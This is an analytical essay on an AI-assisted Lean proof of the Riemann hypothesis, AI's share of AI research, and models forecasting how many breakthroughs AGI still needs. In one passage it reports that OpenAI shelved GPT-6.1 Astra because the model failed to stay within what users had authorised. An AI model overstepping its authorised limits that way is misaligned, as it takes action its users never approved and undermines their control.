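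Within a day, the joint statement *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the Lean and Mathlib communities, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The statement covers four points:

- Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
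- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The third point matters because Lean can't check whether a theorem states the famous problem or only something similar. The communities certified only the classical Riemann hypothesis. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports checks that also cover the generalised version for Dirichlet *L*-functions. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled all 175,187 files and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the roughly 1.5 million declarations behind them and found no errors.

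### What mathematicians still have to understand

Mathematicians were certain the theorem was true long before they understood why. After the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, ranked the result as the least "digested" of three that appeared the same day (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its discoverer did not fully understand.

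On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that, according to Rubinstein's analysis, the proof connects the distribution of primes to elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation) and theta functions. It constructs objects that must be divisible by a very high power of a prime and yet cannot be very large. The conflict between these two properties plays the same part as the repeated zeros and the limited degree in Stepanov's argument.

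A human-readable proof is still some way off. Rubinstein's guide, a 265-page working draft that he wrote with three AI systems, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. He takes some inputs from the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but, by its own account, does not derive one essential arithmetic bound. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, relied heavily on AI, and nobody has independently reviewed either in full. The start-up Axiom Math has announced an extension to other zeta functions. The extension rests on three admitted outside assumptions, which reviewers have not yet matched to published theorems.

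International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal had published a complete, readable account of the proof as of early December. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. Alessandro Masullo released a draft of a rival proof, more than 900 pages long and written without AI, on the same day as Alpöge's. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people have since used AI to find possible problems in Masullo's proof.

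### Whether the proof needed a new idea

In March 2026 Tao told Patel that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. In October he said that a proof would require something beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make progress around 2050. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* recounts both remarks and concludes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics.

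Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, mapped five formal proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, and 29 per cent of its links join different fields, both the highest of the five. He made the map automatically, mostly from file names, and says he is no mathematician, so the numbers are rough. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's brute-force search in chess, except that the search for a proof goes broadly across all of mathematics as well as deeply into one line of argument.

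The comparison with chess explains the breadth of Claude's search but understates its judgment. Blind search in mathematics runs into Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, so Claude must have had a good sense of which few arguments to try. The proposal of √*X* lifts is the clearest example.

Even if the result is recombination, as a sceptic can still say, recombination was enough for a problem that leading experts thought was out of AI's reach. This makes the first step of the sceptics' argument much weaker. Past advances in AI also recombined existing ideas. Reasoning models combined two existing techniques, reinforcement learning and writing out intermediate steps, and the transformer relied on attention, which translation networks were already using. If the next standard breakthrough is of this sort, a system that can only recombine ideas might find it.

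The proof also surprised forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Metaculus forecast a proof in 2035 just beforehand, and in the 2040s as late as July. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the proof answers a common objection to earlier results, that AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign.

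### Successes with and without a denominator

A single spectacular proof shows what AI can do but not how often it succeeds, and the autumn's other headline results have the same limitation. In September OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In OpenAI's proof, a fluid pushed by an outside force reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted related papers that day. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had pressed him to drop Alpöge as co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor, and Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory". On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result that needs no outside force. They used AI heavily and formalised the result in Lean, although Tao thinks the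 written paper needs more work.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, writes that each solved a well-known and important open problem, while Understanding AI counts 706 significant results. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, which McBurnett ran through checking software and found internally consistent, without claiming to understand them. OpenAI said that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Even if all 722 are right, calculating the model's success rate would require knowing how many problems it attempted.

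Epoch AI did measure a success rate, using problems by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. With a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68, about 3 per cent. With so few successes, the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 10 per cent. A larger budget might also raise the rate, and nobody has said what the Riemann proof cost.

These results are compatible. AI can now solve some extremely hard problems when an expert picks the approach and keeps pushing, but it solves few problems from a given list on a limited budget. That low success rate is the better guide to what would happen if a laboratory gave its AI a list of unsolved machine learning problems and waited.

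### How much AI research AI does

The most direct estimate of AI's role in AI research comes from Anthropic, which said in September that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A model may overrate work that resembles its own, and outsiders have not repeated the exercise. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real, but the share itself is uncertain.

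Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Leading research is much harder than writing code, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor proxy for the share of research it does.

If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no human time, and Claude gave no help with the rest, the same staff would get through 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as much. Doubling the pace would take a share of 50 per cent, or a good deal of help with the remaining work. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The following month, METR estimated that the pace had nearly doubled, but its interval extends to both sides of a doubling, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's computing power was also growing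 fast, which makes it harder to isolate AI's contribution.

OpenAI said on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The label looks generous given the company's other figures. Its agents still failed at most tasks of four to eight hours in October, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successes at that length needed human intervention. A human intern with that record would need close supervision, though one could run thousands of copies of the AI. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

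Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

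There are only two cases, the authors may favour their own approach to a question, and stronger models have come out since. But the pattern matches METR's finding in November that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful to its staff. In both METR's work and these two cases, the agents could build things, but experts judged that the results did not answer the question well.

### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

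Optimists rely on more than AI's present share of research. They expect each improvement in AI to speed up the research that produces the next one. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that an extra month's worth of progress speeds up research enough to yield a further *r* months' worth, which yields *r*² more, and so on. The total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

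One extra month becomes two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. In both cases the effect dies out unless something else, such as more chips or more staff, keeps driving progress. Progress sustains itself only when *r* reaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

*r* is probably below 1 at present, for three reasons. Experiments need computing power, which AI agents can't create by working faster, and the laboratories already split their chips between research and customers. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last. People still choose the research questions and judge the results, so their time limits progress when everything else speeds up. *r* would rise if agents took over the choosing and judging, or found ways to learn as much from smaller experiments.

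In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam objected that the results of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks were flat. Epoch's index gives him some support. It shows that public models have improved at a steady rate since 2024, even though AI has written more and more of the code behind them. If this feedback were already strong, improvement should be accelerating.

The answer to Naam is that the public record lags behind the labs' work. METR found its acceleration in a measure that includes Anthropic's unreleased models, and OpenAI's own figures at lower success rates roughly doubled between March and October. Neither finding shows that progress sustains itself, because a value of *r* below 1 would produce a jump from one steady pace to a faster one.

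### From proofs to missing ideas in AI

Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI's ability to build AI. Understanding AI, by contrast, takes seriously the possibility that systems able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics could still struggle to plan a wedding.

Mathematics meets Yudkowsky's condition unusually well. The Riemann hypothesis was stated exactly before anyone tried to prove it. Attempting a proof takes only computation, and a checker rejects false proofs. A search can therefore try many bad ideas at little risk, since a failed attempt wastes only the time spent on it.

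Some AI research also yields results that can be measured within hours or days, such as a faster way to multiply matrices or a training recipe that reaches the same score with less computing power. AI agents should do well on problems like these, and better efficiency would ease the limits set by the supply of chips and electricity.

The missing abilities are harder to test, partly because a new training method can look better by luck. The table assumes that one idea in a thousand works, and that a test passes 80 per cent of the good ideas and 5 per cent of the bad ones.

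| Stage | Good ideas left | Bad ideas left | Share of survivors that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| After one test | 0.80 | 50 | 1.6% |
| After two tests | 0.64 | 2.5 | 20% |
| After three tests | 0.51 | 0.12 | 80% |

Nearly everything that passes the first round is worthless. But the second and third rounds add only about 50 tests, so noise alone is not a serious obstacle if the first thousand tests are affordable. The price of the first round matters more. It costs 1 million dollars at 1,000 dollars a test, and 10 billion dollars at 10 million dollars a test.

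Laboratories save money by testing methods on small models, but this creates a worse problem than noise, because the results may not hold for large models. Training models to reason at length, for example, worked only at scale, so small tests would have rejected it however often they were repeated. Conversely, the replay methods that stop small models from forgetting may fail in a model the size of Astra.

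An even more basic difference is that "learns from its work as an employee does", unlike a theorem, has no agreed formal statement. A system could therefore pass any particular test and still lack the ability, as happened with reading comprehension. Someone has to judge whether the test captures what matters, and the agents in Kirgis's case studies and METR's trials fell short at that kind of judgement.

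The claim that current systems cannot invent their successors can mean two things. One is that they cannot contribute ideas that experts would count as important, and the Riemann proof is strong evidence against that, even after a generous allowance for Alpöge's guidance. The other is that they cannot yet run an AI research programme by themselves, choosing the question and recognising a good answer. The evidence so far supports this second claim, but it is thin, comes mostly from models that newer ones have overtaken, and gives no reason to think the limit is permanent.

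The distinction also suggests where AI might first help with continual learning. To find out whether an agent keeps improving, researchers have to run it on hundreds of jobs and compare it with a matched copy that has no memory. If they could shorten that comparison to a reliable overnight test, agents could use it to check thousands of methods, much as Claude could use Lean to check thousands of lines of argument.

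## Estimating how many breakthroughs remain and testing the estimate

Every forecast of AGI contains a guess about how many ideas are missing and how long each will take to find. Most forecasters leave this guess unstated, but in a few models and essays it is explicit enough that a reader can change it and see how the forecast date moves.

### Counting past insights

The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model on the assumption that AI advances by accumulating insights, which are gains in understanding that let a system do more without more resources. Epoch AI described the model around the end of 2022 in a review of forecasts of general or "transformative" AI. The model works in four steps.

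1. The builders listed past discoveries that they considered at least as significant as long short-term memory, a network design from 1997 that helped networks retain information over long sequences.
2. They fitted a straight line to the number of such discoveries since 1945.
3. The user chooses a probability distribution for the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found.
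4. The model extends the line until the list is complete, which gives a probability of AGI by each year.

In Epoch AI's summary, the chance of AGI is 4 per cent by 2030, 8 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100.

The historical list matters less than it seems to. Suppose that the line starts from zero in 1945 and that researchers had found a share *f* of the insights by 2026. It took 81 years to find that share, so at the same pace the rest will take

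years left = 81 × (1 − *f*) / *f*

The number of insights on the list has cancelled out, and a list of 30 gives the same answer as a list of 300.

| Share already found | Years left | Year of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2030 |
| 90% | 9 | 2035 |
| 75% | 27 | 2053 |
| 50% | 81 | 2107 |
| 10% | 729 | 2755 |

Nobody can observe *f*, and the whole range of respectable opinion about AGI fits between the top row and the fourth.

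Instead of picking a share, a user can use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail. If researchers have found *n* insights, the chance that AGI needs more than *x* of them is then (*n*/*x*)^α. A smaller α makes a very long list more likely. Starting from 2020, 75 years after the line begins, the chance that AGI has still not arrived *t* years later is (75 / (75 + *t*))^α. With α at 0.23, this simplified version gives a 3 per cent chance of AGI by 2030, 7 per cent by 2050 and 15 per cent by 2100, close to the published figures, and a median in the 35th century. Raising α to 1 gives chances of 12, 29 and 52 per cent and moves the median to 2095, more than a thousand years earlier.

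Epoch AI also points out that the straight line could be wrong in either direction, because researchers may already have found the easy insights, or a larger field may find the next ones faster. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted them, they gave this one a weight of 3 per cent.

There is some evidence that insights are the wrong thing to count. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes an analysis of 809 large language models released between 2022 and 2025. Scale alone explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, while techniques and algorithms mattered more for models further back. A list of discoveries would therefore miss most of what raised the best scores in those years. But the analysis covered only language models, so it cannot show how much an idea that replaced them would improve performance.

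### Forecasting from failure alone

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used even less information. His method, called semi-informative priors, uses little more than how long people have been trying to build AGI without success.

The estimate starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next attempt a 1 / (*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* attempts have all failed. Davidson took 1956, when AI became a field, as a natural starting date. If each year since then counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, and the chance of success in the following year was 1 in 66. The chance of success at some point in the 16 years to 2036 was about 20 per cent.

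Laplace's rule implies that the field had a 50 per cent chance of success in its first year, which is absurd for a goal this hard. Davidson replaced that figure with a lower first-year probability *p*, which the forecaster can set by looking at other ambitious research goals. The chance of success within the next *m* attempts becomes

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1)

| Chance of success in the first year, *p* | Chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 |
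|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

Epoch AI's overall estimate using the method is 6 per cent by 2030, 11 per cent by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2100. The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attempt is a year of one researcher's work, and the field does as much research in the next eight years as in its whole history, Laplace's rule gives about a 50 per cent chance of success in those eight years. Counting attempts in calendar years instead gives 10 per cent.

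The method is a useful starting point because it keeps a forecaster from beginning with a very high or very low number for no reason. Its weakness as a final estimate is that each year without AGI lowers the estimate for the next, however much progress was made. Under Laplace's rule, 2026 reduces the yearly chance from 1 in 71 to 1 in 72, even though an AI system helped prove the Riemann hypothesis that year.

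Most later models forecast from computing power. AI Futures (2025) traces the approach back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI in 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a human brain and arrived at a median of 2050. Davidson himself later built a model of this kind that adds the speed-up from AI's own research. These models measure the distance to AGI in computation and count better methods as extra computation, so they leave out the possibility that AGI needs an idea that no amount of either would supply. Epoch AI thinks the very late dates in models like the Median Group's mostly correspond to futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen.

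### Alexander's argument about new paradigms

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander grants the sceptics' premise that language models can never become AGI. He argues that AGI still need not be far away, and asks how new the new paradigm has to be.

He lists the landmarks that led to present systems: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length (2024). He treats the list as an evolutionary tree and asks where the branch that leads to AGI splits off. He argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. LeCun thinks the field went wrong at language models, so in his view AGI needs an advance about as big as the transformer.

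To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If nothing is special about today, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval between the last paradigm and the next. When the last one arrived *A* years ago, the chance that the next arrives within *t* years is then

*t* / (*A* + *t*)

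The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for its successor is nine years, with a 25 per cent chance that it comes within three (3/12). Deep learning is 16 years old, which gives a median of 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. People who expect language models to reach AGI think it will happen in roughly three to five years. So someone who is sure that AGI needs a new paradigm still has reason to take an early date seriously.

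Alexander expects the real wait to be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown very fast and AI will soon add to it. He also expects little delay between the invention and its full use. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the laboratories already have the computing power.

He also argues that laboratories will not begin the search while language models keep improving with scale, because they have no reason to risk anything else. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing alternatives, after which progress resumes from where it stopped, at the same rate. On this view, extrapolating the present trend is the best forecast even if language models never become AGI.

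The formula also lends sceptics some support, since it implies the same 25 per cent chance (9/36) that the wait for the transformer's successor will last more than 27 years. Lindy's law therefore counts equally against confidence in a long or a short delay.

The estimate also depends heavily on where the branch splits off. If deep learning itself was the wrong turn, the last shared ancestor is the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, and the 25 per cent point is 20 years away. If the missing piece is only as big as the reasoning models of 2024, it is eight months away. Somebody who applied the rule in 1976, nine years after the perceptron, would have expected the next landmark on Alexander's list by about 1985, but it came in 2010. Under the rule, there was a 21 per cent chance of waiting at least that long, so the delay does not refute it, but the rule cannot exclude a gap of four decades between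 landmarks.

Alexander's calculation gives a 25 per cent chance of one new paradigm within three years. If AGI needs two in succession, each with a median wait of nine years, the chance of getting both in that time is about 4 per cent.

The smooth handover is the weakest part of the argument, because it assumes that one of the existing ideas will work. Researchers knew that the perceptron needed extra layers, for example, but took years to find a good way to train them. Even if an existing idea does work, a paradigm that takes over in 2032 will not scale at the old rate if growth in computing power slows around 2030.

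In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a reply to an earlier essay by Alexander, Marcus answers "probably so". Alexander thinks Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else. If that something else has to come from outside neural networks, the transformer's age is little help in predicting how soon anyone will find it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a different kind of objection. In *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, he considers the possibility of an undiscovered paradigm far more powerful than language models. The usual reply is that somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly, many years after people could have invented them, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. If he is right, only one idea may be missing, and its arrival would break from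 the present trend, so benchmark scores would not predict it.

### How the count changes the odds

Alexander's case for a short wait, like Hassabis's "one or two", depends on how many advances are needed. If breakthroughs arrive at random with a steady average wait of *w* years, the chance that a particular one arrives within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*t*/*w*). With an average wait of three years, the chance of getting one within three years is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

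If *k* breakthroughs have to come one after another, the chance of finishing within *t* years is

1 − e^(−*x*) (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!), where *x* = *t*/*w*

The probability of at least two breakthroughs in the same three years is 1 − 2/e, or 26 per cent. The table gives the probability for different average waits between breakthroughs. The nine-year wait is the age of the transformer. The three-year wait is roughly the recent pace on Alexander's list, which has two advances in the seven years after the transformer.

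| Breakthroughs left | Within 3 years, 1-year waits | Within 3 years, 3-year waits | Within 3 years, 9-year waits | Within 10 years, 3-year waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 63% | 28% | 96% |
| 2 | 80% | 26% | 4% | 85% |
| 3 | 58% | 8% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 5 | 18% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 24% |

These figures cover only the search for ideas. If turning the last breakthrough into AGI takes another year of engineering, the 63 per cent falls to 49 per cent.

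Breakthroughs can happen in parallel. If two separate groups work on two problems at the same time, each with an average wait of three years, the chance that both succeed within three years is 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 per cent. For five problems it is 10 per cent. This matters for continual learning, which Khoja and Hiscott count as one problem and Akinrele and colleagues divide into four. With the same average wait for each discovery, the chance of solving continual learning within three years is 63 per cent if it takes one discovery, 16 per cent if it takes four that people can pursue in parallel, and 2 per cent if each of the four depends on the one before.

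AI could shorten the wait between breakthroughs. At the start of 2025, Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, described a slow and a fast path to AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*. On the slow path, breakthroughs on the scale of transformers or reasoning models come once every few years, and AI roughly doubles the speed of the people looking for them. Halving an average wait of three years raises the chance of finishing within three years from 63 to 86 per cent if one breakthrough remains, from 26 to 59 per cent if two remain, and from 0.4 to 5 per cent if five remain. Doubling the speed of research therefore makes finishing within three years much more likely if only one or two breakthroughs are missing, but still leaves it unlikely if five are.

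AI also may not speed up the search for ideas of every size. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that present AI excels at prediction within an existing framework, whereas a paradigm shift replaces the framework with a simpler one. It argues that a system trained on nineteenth-century measurements of electricity and magnetism might have predicted further measurements perfectly but never found radio, which grew out of Maxwell's four equations. The Riemann proof does not contradict this, since as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. If the argument is right, AI will shorten the wait for standard breakthroughs more than for paradigm shifts.

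The number of gaps that nobody has noticed matters most of all. Some gaps become visible only when an earlier one has closed, just as companies learned what expert systems cost to maintain only after using them for years. Suppose that closing a gap reveals *r* new ones on average. Starting from *g* named gaps, the total is

*g* (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = *g* / (1 − *r*), if *r* is less than 1.

If two named gaps remain and each takes three years to close, one after the other, the expected wait is six years when *r* is 0, twelve when it is 0.5 and thirty when it is 0.8. If *r* is 1 or more, closing gaps doesn't reduce the expected number remaining. Two forecasters who agree on every named gap and on the speed of research could still differ by decades because they assume different values of *r*.

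### Testing a claim that little remains

A forecaster cannot measure *r* in advance, but others can check the forecaster's claim as gaps close, provided the claim was specific before the results came in. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, by Khoja and Hiscott, makes the most specific claim available, so it is a good test case for six requirements.

1. The claimant names the gaps beforehand. Khoja and Hiscott named eight in October 2025 and assigned a size of advance to each. Hassabis gave Kantrowitz a list of missing abilities and a number of breakthroughs, without saying which breakthrough would close which gap.
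2. Each gap has a fixed measure, including a human score and a harness. Astra's two very different results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much room for argument an unspecified harness leaves. Khoja and Hiscott had tests with human scores for spatial reasoning, but continual learning still has no agreed measure.
3. The weakest ability decides the result. GPT-5's total was more than twice GPT-4's, while both scored zero for storing long-term memories.
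4. Somebody counts the gaps that people notice only after earlier ones have closed. A weakness should count as new if it is on none of the claimant's lists, capable adults do not share it, and a better harness does not remove it.
5. The evidence includes open-ended work that no program can mark. Experts should judge it without knowing whether a person or a machine did it, and people outside the developer should choose the assignments.
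6. The claimant says what result would change their mind, and by when. Khoja gave an 80 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2030. A miss would count against him, though he allowed one chance in five for it. Brockman, by contrast, left users to decide whether Astra was AGI, and no result can contradict that.

Counting new gaps is the hardest of these to do fairly. Two weaknesses that have become prominent since October 2025 have no entry of their own among the ten abilities behind Khoja's forecast. One is failing to stay reliably within what a user has authorised, which led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The other is misjudging whether a piece of research answers its question, as the agents did in METR's trials and in the two NeurIPS cases. A defender of the forecast could reply that neither is new, because other inventories already included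 goal drift and work whose results are hard to check. That reasonably defends the field's foresight, but it gives less support to the claim that only the ten abilities remain.

People who set the test also have to avoid adding gaps too freely. A determined critic can always find some task on which a system does badly, and if any such task counts, *r* can never fall below 1. A weakness therefore counts only if capable adults do not share it and it remains under a better harness.

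### Testing a claim that a winter is near

People who forecast a winter need the same discipline but often show less of it, because they can always cite a fall in share prices as evidence. They should say how far funding will fall, over what period and by whose figures. For example, they might predict that the combined capital spending of the four largest cloud companies will fall by a third and stay down for two years. They should also choose a measure of interest, such as conference submissions or the number of new students, since a winter requires both funding and interest to fall.

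AGI requires every ability, so it makes sense to judge it by the weakest one, but judging funding that way would be misleading. Borrowing costs could ruin CoreWeave while the largest companies kept raising their budgets. Funding has collapsed only if the best-financed companies have cut back too.

A forecast of a plateau should name the ability that will not improve and how long it will stay that way. Chollet came close to this with ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles defeated larger and larger language models for years, so when reasoning models solved them, people could see what had changed. Sceptics should also count the obstacles they named that were later overcome. For example, some forecast that developers would run out of good text before 2026, but researchers have since revised the date and found substitutes. A long list of such obstacles should count against sceptics, just as a long list of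 unnoticed gaps should count against optimists.

McDermott's 1984 worst case meets most of these requirements. It had a five-year horizon and consequences anyone could check, so people can still judge how much of it came true.

### Which evidence separates the views

A result is informative only if the two sides expected it to different degrees. Bayes's rule states this exactly. If somebody starts with odds between two views, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by

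(probability of the evidence if little remains) / (probability of the evidence if much remains)

The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. They start from a 50 per cent chance that little remains. "No new gap" means that none appears in the two years after a named gap closes.

| Evidence | Probability if little remains | Probability if much remains | Chance that little remains afterwards |
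|---|---|---|---|
| A named gap closes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| It closes and no new gap appears | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.6 × 0.2 | 82% |
| It closes and a new gap appears | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.8 | 33% |

Closing a named gap barely changes the odds that few breakthroughs remain, because a sensible sceptic also expects it to close. Machines beat the world chess champion and learned to translate, and neither success brought general intelligence. Whether a new gap then appears matters much more. If one does, the optimist's view is less likely than it was at the start, even though the predicted gap closed.

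A rising benchmark moves the odds even less. If the optimist gives another record score a probability of 0.95 and the sceptic gives it 0.9, a new record raises the probability of the optimist's view from 50 to only 51 per cent. This is the main weakness of the argument from momentum as evidence of how much is left, and it arises because most sceptics no longer predict that the curves will flatten next year.

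How much a result should change a sceptic's mind depends on what the sceptic predicted beforehand. Someone who gave a named gap only a 0.1 chance of closing should move from even odds to 89 per cent when it does. People who said that AI could not prove a famous theorem without a new paradigm should revise their view by about this much for an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while people who said only that it could not run a research programme should revise theirs much less.

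Finding no new gaps is strong evidence only after long, varied use by outsiders. If laboratories withhold their strongest models, or customers use agents only for short jobs, new gaps will probably not appear whichever view is right. If the probabilities of finding none under the two views are 0.9 and 0.8, rather than 0.7 and 0.2, then finding none raises even odds to only 53 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive results in this way is also valid only if each probability takes account of the earlier results. If a single training method improved three benchmarks, those gains are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

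By the same calculation, a stock-market fall is weak evidence of a winter. Suppose somebody thinks a winter has a 20 per cent chance. They expect technology shares to fall by a fifth with probability 0.9 if a winter is coming and, because such falls are fairly common, 0.4 if it is not. Seeing such a fall should raise their estimate to 36 per cent. Suppose they also expect the largest cloud companies to cut capital spending two years in a row with probability 0.8 if a winter is coming and 0.05 if it is not. Seeing those cuts alone should raise their estimate from 20 to 80 per cent.

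### Published lists of indicators

Newman drew up his list so that the public could tell which path AI was on. If AGI was coming within a few years, he expected major progress on many indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. By AGI he meant AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 per cent of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. Even on his fast path, he could hardly imagine AGI arriving before the end of 2028. The table compares his main indicators with the evidence in early December 2026.

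| Newman's indicator | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models reach superhuman scores on very hard tests | Strong: Astra exhausted the hardest level of FrontierMath |
| The same training works where answers are not simply right or wrong | Weak: METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful |
| People use AI for longer and longer tasks | Mixed: time horizons grew from one hour to at least 16 in about a year, but OpenAI's agents still fail at most real tasks of four to eight hours |
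| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Mixed: 40 per cent of the largest firms are scaling up agents, with no rise in the share reporting an effect on profit |
| Spending on data centres grows geometrically | Strong: about 1.7 times a year at the largest cloud companies |
| At least one breakthrough a year as big as the first reasoning models | Doubtful: it is hard to name one from 2025 or 2026 |

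The last row matters most for estimating how many breakthroughs remain. Newman suspected that AGI would need advances in continual learning and in the use of "knowledge in the world", such as notes and to-do lists that a system writes and revises for itself. Better harnesses have supplied a good part of the advances in using such knowledge, but continual learning has not reached users. Overall, the indicators that can be improved with money or practice on tasks with checkable results have mostly arrived on schedule, while those that need judgement or lasting learning are behind.

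That pattern is some evidence against Newman's fast path, but his list of indicators is also biased. He wrote it when reasoning models such as o1 and o3 were the newest advance, so it describes the route to AGI that looked most likely then. A laboratory could reach AGI through many moderate improvements without meeting the last indicator.

Sarma and colleagues proposed triggers for governments to reconsider their plans. For example, planners who assume AGI is far away would need to revise that assumption if an AI system completed several-week software projects by itself, or if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research.

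The software trigger may be close. Two working weeks is 80 hours, or 2.3 doublings from the 16-hour horizon that METR measured in March 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 80 hours around January 2027. That would be at a 50 per cent success rate, however, and few managers would say that a system with that success rate completes projects by itself. METR's current tasks are also too short to confirm an 80-hour horizon. For the research trigger, the nearest figure is Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's research and development, though "leads" may not mean "substantially automates". Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to agree on a standard measure, since outsiders otherwise have to infer the level of automation from indirect signs.

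Both lists track what AI can do and how fast it spreads. Newman's also counts breakthroughs, so it is the better guide to how many are left. The two RAND triggers are easier to check, but they detect only faster progress, so planners who relied on them alone would get no warning of a plateau. Neither list includes the rate at which new gaps appear as old ones close, although the odds above are most sensitive to it.

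Measuring that rate would cost little because the inventories of 2025 and 2026 are already public and dated. A group that does not sell AI could combine them into one register, record which gaps close and by what measure, and add weaknesses that heavy users report and testers reproduce. After two or three years, the register would give a first estimate of *r*. It would still miss gaps that take a decade to appear, and it would depend on companies letting outsiders use their strongest systems long enough to find weaknesses.
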